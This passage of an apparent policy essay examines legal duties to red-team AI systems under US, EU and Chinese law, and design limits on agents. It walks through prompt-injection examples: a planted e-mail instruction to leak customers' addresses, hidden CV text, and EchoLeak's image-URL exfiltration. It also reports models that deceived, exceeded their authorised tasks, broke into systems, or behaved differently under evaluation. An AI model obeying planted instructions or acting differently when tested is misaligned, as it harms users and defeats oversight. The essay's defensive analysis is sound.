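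After a breach, the shop would show the court its threat model, its record of attacks and repairs, and the results of the repeat test. The customers' expert would explain what a competent tester would have tried, so nobody has to write a list of attacks in advance. Courts can also demand more than an industry usually does. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges it lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them.

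AI agents make it harder to decide who was careless. If the shop's agent pays a forbidden refund, the shop can blame the model, and the AI company can blame the way the shop connected it to the payment system. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts trace the agent's behaviour to the people who shaped it. Courts would treat the agent's safety architecture as evidence of how much care those people took, and work out what developers, deployers and users each contributed before dividing the blame. Records of red teaming would be relevant evidence under this proposal, which is not yet law.

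Causation is a harder obstacle. In the example, the test would have prevented six breaches in ten, so the customers can argue that it would probably have prevented theirs. If it would have prevented only four in ten, skipping it would still have been careless, since the test would have reduced the expected loss by €32,000 (0.04 × €800,000). But the customers would probably lose, because the breach would more likely than not have happened anyway. EchoLeak's victims, had there been any, might have faced this difficulty, because an ordinary test could easily have missed the flaw. American courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and many contracts cap what a software supplier has to pay.

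Liability also weakens the argument about candour. A customer's lawyer can demand a company's test records, and a report of an unrepaired weakness is worse for the company than no report. Companies already commission some security reviews through their lawyers in the hope of keeping the findings out of court. A legal duty to test would at least stop companies from choosing not to test. It would also help victims, because in much of the United States breaking a safety law counts as negligence. However, a company could cite a weak official test it had passed as proof of care.

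### Existing consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act where customers cannot. It can pursue companies for deceptive practices, such as a misleading claim about security that matters to buyers, and for unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that poor data security can be unfair in this sense, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, whose systems hackers had entered three times. A false statement in a company's published testing framework could be deceptive, which would give the FTC another basis for action.

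The FTC did not need Congress to pass an AI law before it could investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

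Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly count this as a success for existing law, but it also creates a problem for them. Both companies had publicly disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Whatever prompted the investigation, the next company with an embarrassing incident may be more reluctant to disclose it.

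Relying on consumer law still requires someone to define good testing. The FTC's data security settlements have often required a company to get an outside assessment every two years for twenty years, which amounts to a testing duty for one company after the damage is done. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do.

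### What companies have done without a testing duty

The best recent evidence for the voluntary view is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

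No law required OpenAI to hold the model back for failing those tests, and delay is expensive in a competitive market, so the decision counts against the claim that companies test only for show. It is weaker evidence about vulnerability testing, because the reported problems concerned the model's own conduct and not its resistance to attackers. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful. OpenAI set the standard itself and could lower it next time.

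Other companies' records vary widely. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, used company documents and a survey to compare the outside testing of eight developers' models.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Reported attacks on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and other safeguard tests |
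| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | None listed; both studied misaligned behaviour |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, unnamed | Some red teaming, without details |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | No details |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government-linked academy | None listed |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

A blank entry does not prove that a company did no outside testing, and some of these companies have done more since. Anthropic and OpenAI now let some evaluators work inside the company, and Meta has promised to hire an external auditor under the White House accord. Even so, the differences between companies selling similar products are large. OpenAI's longest period of access for an outside tester was between two and three weeks, while xAI reported more than five weeks but did not name the testers.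 A buyer could not tell from this which model was harder to attack.

The comparison also covers only companies that develop models. Far more firms build products around those models, and they receive much less scrutiny.

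## The case for a different duty: approval before release, or limits on what systems may do

Some people who want binding rules for AI want something other than regular testing. One group thinks testing a very capable model after release is too late, and wants the government to examine it beforehand. Another expects repeated attacks to keep finding weaknesses that nobody can remove, and wants the law to restrict what an AI system can access or do.

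### Review by the National Security Agency

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require a review before release. He announced it on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable a serious cyberattack or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

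The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the NSA recommended stronger safeguards, for example against requests for help with hacking, the developer generally could not release the model until it had added them. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A substantial modification to the model would start the process again.

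The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means an understaffed NSA would let models through unexamined, most likely when several were submitted at once. A developer that made a substantial change every month could have its next version ready before the NSA had finished examining the last one.

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that some releases cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. A test six months later might find a serious weakness that the developer could fix only in new versions. The argument is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change or withdraw it after release.

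Gottheimer also argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he accepts that responsible companies worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. He doubts that every developer will do the same.

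The government has already intervened in releases without such a law. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A developer might well prefer a compulsory review with a deadline to requests it cannot predict.

However, the NSA would examine what a model can do, not how easily someone can attack it. It would have reason to try jailbreaks mainly on models with dangerous capabilities. A model without them could pass and then be used in a furniture shop's agent that pays refunds to strangers. The review would probably also have missed EchoLeak and the Salesforce flaw.

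The bill is now with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will push for legislation on the safety of advanced models, but divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

### Government contracts as leverage

The president could introduce a weaker form of approval without waiting for Congress. In a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed that developers get federal contracts only if they had completed an evaluation before release and received approval. The review would cover at least cyberattacks and weapons, using methods that CAISI and its parent agency would develop. It would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing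 to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

A government can usually refuse to buy a product more easily than it can ban it, but the threat works only on companies that want its business. A developer that earns $1 billion a year, including $20 million from federal contracts, could fail the review, lose 2% of its revenue and release the model anyway. The group also asked for a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department with the power to impose civil penalties.

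The letter suggests that reviewers should step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Any approval system needs a rule like this, because an official who can delay a product worth billions has considerable leverage in an unrelated negotiation.

Even this group calls pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient" and also recommends compulsory incident reporting. It cites unauthorised access to Mythos as evidence that a serious incident can happen whether or not a developer has released the model.

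Three months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a fuller plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which relies mainly on scheduled reviews. Federal teams would test models at critical points in their development and use, while other examiners inspected the developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. Each developer would have to explain its red teaming and why it was sufficient, and state in advance when it would stop development or withdraw a model. In an emergency the government could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

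This plan shows that government control over releases and regular testing can work together. A defunct Senate bill from December 2024 also combined them. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a review office with standards for red teaming and a ban on deploying risky models. A simpler combination would be for the government to approve a model for a fixed period, such as six months, and renew the approval only after testers had tried new attacks on its safeguards. That would deal with outdated test results, but it would still not cover the shop that connects an approved model to its payment system.

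### The "security theater" criticism

Approval and regular testing both depend on tests that do more than reassure people. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed the research literature and several exercises that companies had run, and found little agreement on what red teaming was for, what testers should attack, who should do it, or what should happen afterwards. They concluded that red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to security theater.

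The criticism was fair for much of the red teaming done at the time. A company could invite a few people to attack a chatbot for an afternoon, announce that it had done so and change nothing. A law that required only "red teaming" would have allowed this to continue.

Supporters of testing can reply that the paper criticises vague tests and proposes a list of questions for testers to settle before and after an exercise. A testing duty could require testers to answer them. The record of testing has also improved since 2024, and Anthropic's tests of its browser agent, which accompanied stronger safeguards, were more than theatre.

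The reply is weaker for attacks that nobody has tried. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also say that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An honest and competent test can therefore give too favourable a result.

Other kinds of rule can also become formalities. A government can approve a model after reading little more than the developer's own report, and a company can comply with a rule on human supervision by employing someone to approve the system's decisions without checking them.

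### Why limits may matter more than tests

Testing and retraining make an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can often try again at almost no cost. Take the 0.2% chance of success on a single attempt against Claude Opus 5. If every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be:

1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86%

The true figure is probably lower, because attempts are not fully independent. If they were, the rate for 15 attempts would be 3.0%, but the measured rate was 2.0%. A shop might also notice a thousand strange e-mails. Still, a rate that sounds negligible may be too high for a system that anyone can write to.

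Limits such as allowing refunds only to the original card reduce what an attacker gains, however often attacks succeed. For this reason, David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs but not in a language model, so David C wants designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use.

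The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a company that lets an agent approve purchases and, to save trouble, gives it broad access to the company's finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its job. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of these agencies is the NSA, which would review models under Gottheimer's bill.

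Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in August 2026 not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. The advice followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. For riskier uses, the centre recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, blocking network connections by default where possible, and giving it only the access its task requires. It also wants organisations to be able to stop an agent immediately.

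### Removing one of three powers

In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together make an AI agent easy to exploit: it reads text from untrusted sources, has access to private data, and can send information out. Many useful agents have all three.

The furniture shop's agent reads e-mails from strangers, looks up orders and writes replies. An attacker could send a complaint containing an instruction to look up the last 50 customers and e-mail him their addresses. Removing any one of the agent's three abilities would stop this attack but make the agent less useful.

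| What the shop removes | How it could do so | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Customers pick an order and a type of complaint from menus | The agent cannot deal with problems the menus leave out |
| Private data | The agent sees only general information, such as the returns policy | Staff must answer every question about a particular order |
| Sending information out | The agent drafts replies and staff send them | The shop saves less time, and busy staff may not read the drafts closely |

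The shop doesn't always have to remove a power completely. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person has. The shop could ask customers to log in, and an ordinary program could then give the agent access to only that customer's orders. An attacker who took complete control of the agent would see only his own orders.

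Designers still have to find every route by which data can leave the system. EchoLeak sent data through the web address of an image, which few people would think of as sending a message. Removing one of the three powers also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An agent without access to private data could still pay a forbidden refund if it could read e-mails and issue payments. When Meta adopted a similar rule in October 2025, it widened the third power to include actions that change something, such as making a payment, and called for human supervision of any agent that needed all three.

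### What safer designs cost

Researchers have tried to keep more of an agent's usefulness by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), describe a system called CaMeL. At the shop it would work roughly like this:

1. One model receives the shop's own instruction to handle a late delivery. It writes a short program that finds the order number, checks the delivery date and offers a refund if the sofa is late. It never sees the customer's e-mail.
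2. Another model reads the e-mail and extracts the order number. It has no tools, so it cannot look up other customers or pay anyone, whatever the e-mail tells it to do.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before any payment or message, it checks a written policy, such as "refund only the card used for this order".

A planted instruction to e-mail 50 addresses can no longer add a step to the program. The attacker might still get the reading model to report the wrong order number, so the policy has to account for false information.

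CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for a system that handles money, but the score doesn't include the work of writing and maintaining the policies. People also stop reading permission requests if the system makes too many.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues say they think agents that can take on any task are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for specific jobs. In their strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. This would suit a shop that handles the same five complaints every day, but it would remove most of the value of an assistant like Copilot, which people buy because it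 can read their documents and help with almost anything.

Limiting a system's tools also does not prevent harm that comes from its output alone. In David C's example, hidden text in a CV corrupts the score the recruiter's model produces. A jailbroken chatbot does harm just by explaining how to make a weapon. The recruiter would therefore need a person to read the CVs, and the chatbot's developer would still have to test its safeguards.

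### Turning design advice into law

The British and Australian guidance is advice, and a legislature would have to make it much more precise before enacting it. A law might prohibit agents that read text from strangers and have access to private data from sending information out unless a person approves each message. An inspector could check much of this from a list of the agent's permissions, which is easier than deciding whether an attack success rate of 2% is acceptable.

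But the law would have to define who counts as a stranger. Even an e-mail from a colleague is unsafe if an attacker has taken over the colleague's account. A strict rule would also forbid many assistants that businesses already use, and it could go out of date just as a list of required tests could. If models became far better at ignoring planted instructions, companies would still have to follow restrictions they no longer needed.

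The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 9 September 2026, has a more limited aim. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), it would set federal standards so that businesses and government agencies can see the AI agents operating in their networks and stop dangerous ones. A company would need that ability to enforce any limits, since it cannot restrict an agent it doesn't know it has.

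Limits need testing too, because companies make mistakes in setting and maintaining them, as Salesforce did when its software kept trusting a lapsed web address. Permissions also tend to accumulate. The shop might give its agent access to supplier accounts for one busy week and forget to remove it, which a yearly test could reveal.

These tests can have a much clearer standard for passing than tests of the model. The shop's testers can send the refund command themselves, as if an attacker already controlled the model, and check whether the payment program refuses it. If money reaches a stranger's card even once, the control has failed, and a programmer can find the faulty line of code and correct it.

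## What European Union law requires

The European Union combined several of these ideas in its AI Act of 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, makes companies show that certain other systems meet a list of requirements before selling them, and requires developers of the most capable models to test them by attacking them.

Two of the Act's duties involve vulnerability testing, and both fall mainly on providers, the organisations that develop a model or system and put it on the market. The first covers high-risk AI systems, which are those intended for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and those that are safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. This duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The second covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, and has applied since August 2025.

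David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction illustrates the first duty, because hiring is on the list. Suppose a small company sells the recruiter's scoring tool and rents the model inside it from a large AI company.

### What Article 15 demands of a high-risk system

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find that most of these terms are harder to apply than they appear.

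They read robustness as covering accidents and cybersecurity as covering attacks. It is a robustness problem if the CV tool misreads a smudged scan, and a cybersecurity problem if it follows the hidden instruction. Oddly, the law's wording is stricter about accidents, requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attackers. This may be because a provider has more control over its own errors than over strangers.

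The cybersecurity part lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues say has no established meaning in machine learning. Prompt injection is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and a planted instruction is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Nolte and colleagues suggest testing whether a weakness is AI-specific by asking if it would remain after fixed rules written by a person replaced the model. The CV tool's weakness is AI-specific because a program that only counted years of experience would ignore the hidden instruction. The lapsed web address that Salesforce's software trusted is an ordinary weakness because it would have been a flaw even without a model.

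The "appropriate" level of resilience depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some risk to remain. That is realistic, but the Act sets no numerical limit. If planted instructions succeed 2% of the time, the company must decide whether that is good enough for a tool that affects who gets a job. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage better ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it covers cybersecurity there only under "any other relevant performance metrics".

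"Consistently" is no easier. Suppose testers attack two CV tools once a month. The first has success rates of 2%, 2% and 2%, and the second has 0%, 0% and 6%. Both average 2%, but the second had a very bad month. Researchers often measure this unevenness as variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

first tool: (0² + 0² + 0²) ÷ 3 = 0

second tool: (2² + 2² + 4²) ÷ 3 = 8

Nolte and colleagues think low variance could count as consistent performance under the EU AI Act, but the Act sets no limit on variance. A tool could be consistent in this sense and still fail half the time, as long as its failure rate stayed the same each month.

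They also conclude that a provider should assess each component separately, including the model, and then combine the results. This at least stops a provider from testing only the model. But some weaknesses exist only when the components work together. At the furniture shop, a model that occasionally follows strangers' instructions and a payment program that acts on the model's output without checking it might each seem tolerable when assessed separately.

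None of this explicitly requires the company to attack its tool. Article 15 requires a result, which the company might try to demonstrate with design documents. Article 9 comes closer, because it requires testing before a system goes on sale, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. Those tests have to show that the system meets Article 15, so a company would struggle to defend tests that included no attacks. But a company that tried only a handful of well-known prompt injections could still argue that it had complied.

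### Who checks the result

For most of the listed uses, nobody outside the company has to check the system before it is sold. The CV company reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the tool meets the legal requirements, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Among the listed systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor, called a notified body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

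A manufacturer of a regulated product that contains AI follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Some of those laws let the manufacturer do without a notified body, which is an outside assessor, if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can now do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until such standards or specifications exist, it needs a notified body.

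The CV company also depends on its supplier, the AI company, for much of what a thorough test would need, because it cannot examine the rented model's parameters. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the CV company needs to comply. It does not specify how much access that is, and a small customer is in a weak position to negotiate.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of hardware and software products. Most of that law applies from December 2027. It is clearer than the AI Act in one respect, because it requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular" security tests and to fix vulnerabilities without delay. But it sets no testing interval either, and a manufacturer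 could test its software thoroughly while giving little attention to the model.

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance, following a written plan. The July amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Monitoring is useful against attacks that leave signs, but a hidden instruction in a CV might leave none, and the company would see only a candidate with a high score.

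A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer conforms must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The law sets no schedule for repeating attack tests.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. Because the standards and many of the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule, the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

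Systems already on the market may have much longer to comply. If the CV company sells its first copy in November 2027, it doesn't have to comply until it significantly changes the tool's design, and it can keep selling new copies until then. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption will probably not last long for products built on language models, because companies often replace the model, which is surely a significant change. But the exemption gives providers a reason to delay any improvement that might count as a significant change, even a better defence against planted instructions.

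The European Union also exempted machinery, such as factory robots, from the direct application of Article 15. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Nolte and colleagues note that the Commission originally wanted the AI standards by 30 April 2025. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is dated May 2026.

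Clause 11 of the draft deals with verification and testing. CEN and CENELEC begin it with life-cycle triggers, the points at which testing is due. Separate parts then cover:

- resistance to poisoning
- adversarial testing
- confidentiality
- exploitation of the model or algorithm
- composite and red-team tests

The clause's section on adversarial testing covers which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the test, and what to assume the attacker knows, which distinguishes black-box from white-box tests. The clause ends with acceptance criteria.

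This is far more definite than Article 15. A provider that followed the standard could hardly claim that reading design documents was enough. But clause 11 is only about three pages long, and part of one page is too little space to set pass marks for products as different as a CV scorer and a face recognition system. The draft also has about one page on threats to generative AI, including prompt injection, and about two on data poisoning. For the CV company, threats to generative AI should take priority over data poisoning.

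The standard's introduction sets out two principles that make it more flexible. CEN and CENELEC accept that providers cannot eliminate every cybersecurity risk, so they aim for appropriate resilience rather than a guarantee against all attacks. They also let a provider use a different measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some such freedom is unavoidable because methods are changing so fast. For most of the listed uses, though, no one outside the provider has to read the justification before the product goes on sale.

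StandICT, a catalogue of European standards work, lists the CEN and CENELEC text as a draft. It went to the national standards bodies for comment and could change as a result. It would bring a presumption of conformity only once the Commission had accepted it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Even then, companies could choose another way to comply.

### The duty to attack the most capable models

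The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the threshold would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass it within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

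Article 55 sets out four duties for providers, as summarised by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers must evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks more generally, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. On vulnerability testing, Nolte and colleagues note that providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming. They can do it themselves or use outsiders.

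Article 55, unlike Article 15, explicitly requires adversarial testing, but it is less clear which weaknesses the testers have to look for. A systemic risk is one with a significant impact on, for example, public health, security or society. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon clearly belongs in the test. A planted instruction that gets a shop's AI agent to pay a forbidden refund does not look systemic, although the same weakness might be in a model that thousands of businesses use.

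Nolte and colleagues also ask how secure a model has to be. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level. In English the first could mean a bare minimum and the second something more demanding. But the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both, which suggests that legislators intended no difference. Nolte and colleagues would leave the question to technical standards.

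### What the Code of Practice adds

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice to show providers how they could comply, and its safety and security chapter covers Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support. The Digital Omnibus states that these codes do not grant a presumption of conformity, which CSET described as a strong incentive to sign. Providers can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

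Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and again if they have reason to think their earlier conclusion no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. In between, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as dates, stages of development or changes in who has access.

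This is the closest that the AI Act and its supporting documents come to regular testing. One of the exceptions is for a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report. This avoids unnecessary paperwork, but attackers keep inventing new methods even when a model stays the same.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluators to test a model's safeguards under attack, for example by trying jailbreaks or by training the model further to remove its refusals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a related requirement, that evaluators match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, which might mean giving the model extra tools, more computing time or additional training. If the likely attacker is a skilled criminal group, trying a few old jailbreaks would not be enough.

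The appendix treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. In the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison, OpenAI gave no outside tester access for that long.

Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply with the Code. The comparison rests partly on benchmark results, which are a reasonable way to judge whether a new model is more dangerous but a poor guide to how well it resists attack, since the more capable models in CAISI's contest were not consistently more robust.

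The second exception is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Some such exception is necessary while evaluators are scarce, because otherwise the shortage could keep a model off the market. But it also means that the most unusual risks may go without outside testing, because few people have the expertise to test for them.

Each company sets the risk limits that its own models must meet. CSET explains that signatories must define measurable levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable, so they cannot relax the limits when a release date approaches. They can still choose lenient limits at the start, and the public may never see those limits, because companies have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances.

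### How the two duties compare with a full testing duty

The AI Act settles some of the six elements of a testing duty better than others.

| Element | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Settled, by use and type of product | Mostly settled, by capability and computing power |
| Timing | Partly settled: before sale and after a substantial modification | Partly settled: the Code adds reviews after release and six-monthly reports for the most capable models |
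| Tester | Settled, but usually the provider | Partly settled: the provider, with outsiders under the Code unless an exception applies |
| Method | Open until there is a final standard | Partly settled: the Act requires adversarial testing, and the Code describes how to do it |
| Passing | Open: an "appropriate" level | Open: the company sets its own limits |
| After a finding | Partly settled: correct a system that does not conform, with no fixed deadline for a repair | Partly settled: under the Code, reduce an unacceptable risk and assess it again |

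The testing rules for models are more specific mainly because of the Code. A provider that has not signed it must still comply with Article 55, but can propose its own timing and method for testing.

The two weakest rows are also connected. The Act allows some remaining risk and does not specify how much is acceptable, so finding a vulnerability does not prove that a provider has broken the law. The CV company could discover that one in 50 planted instructions works, record the result, judge it acceptable and leave the tool unchanged. An authority that disagreed would have to argue about what "appropriate" means before it could insist on a repair.

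### Systems outside both categories

Most AI systems are not high-risk. The furniture shop's agent isn't, because answering complaints and paying refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the shop rents one of the leading models, the AI company has to attack the model, but neither Article 15 nor Article 55 requires anyone to attack the agent. If the shop switches to a cheaper model without systemic risk, nobody has to attack the model either. Nolte and colleagues point out that general-purpose models without systemic risk are exempt from the cybersecurity requirements, and that the Act does not regulate single-purpose models.

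A general office assistant like Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Aim Security found EchoLeak, would normally fall into the same gap, but how it is used can change that. An employer that adapts such an assistant to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. The assistant's original provider must then share what it knows about the system's limitations and give access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and a cautious provider will probably put that in its terms.

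The Digital Omnibus created a narrower duty for image and video generators. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Union expects the safeguards to work "demonstrably", to take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them, and to be improved when someone succeeds. A provider would struggle to demonstrate that its safeguards resist circumvention without having tried to get round them itself, although the ban doesn't expressly require it to attack the system.

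Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover many software products that companies sell, but not an agent the shop builds only for itself. Data protection law applies to the shop because orders contain names and addresses, but it requires testing only in general terms.

Financial firms have the most exact testing schedule. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, all but the smallest must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The more significant firms must also undergo an advanced penetration test, based on the methods of real attackers, at least every three years. A bank's AI agent would need yearly testing if it supported such a function. But the bank can choose which tests to run, so it could examine the agent's servers and source code every year without ever testing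 how the agent responds to planted instructions.

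## What China, India, the United Kingdom and Illinois require

The EU AI Act lets providers decide what counts as passing a test, and it sets no schedule for retesting high-risk systems. Some rules elsewhere are more definite. China sets a numerical pass mark, and India expects a security audit every year from an auditor on a government list. The United Kingdom's testing provisions would apply to the furniture shop itself, but they are voluntary. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

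### China's question bank

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the country's Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023. A generative AI service offered to the public must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities if it can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the details of the assessment. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

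The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism, and nine are types of discrimination. The rest include leaking trade secrets, invading privacy and, in fields such as medicine, giving inaccurate answers. An assessor tests a model against them like this:

1. Write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. Update them at least once a month.
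2. Put a random sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model and have people judge the answers. Do the same with another sample of at least 1,000, but have software judge them. In both samples, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
3. Write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

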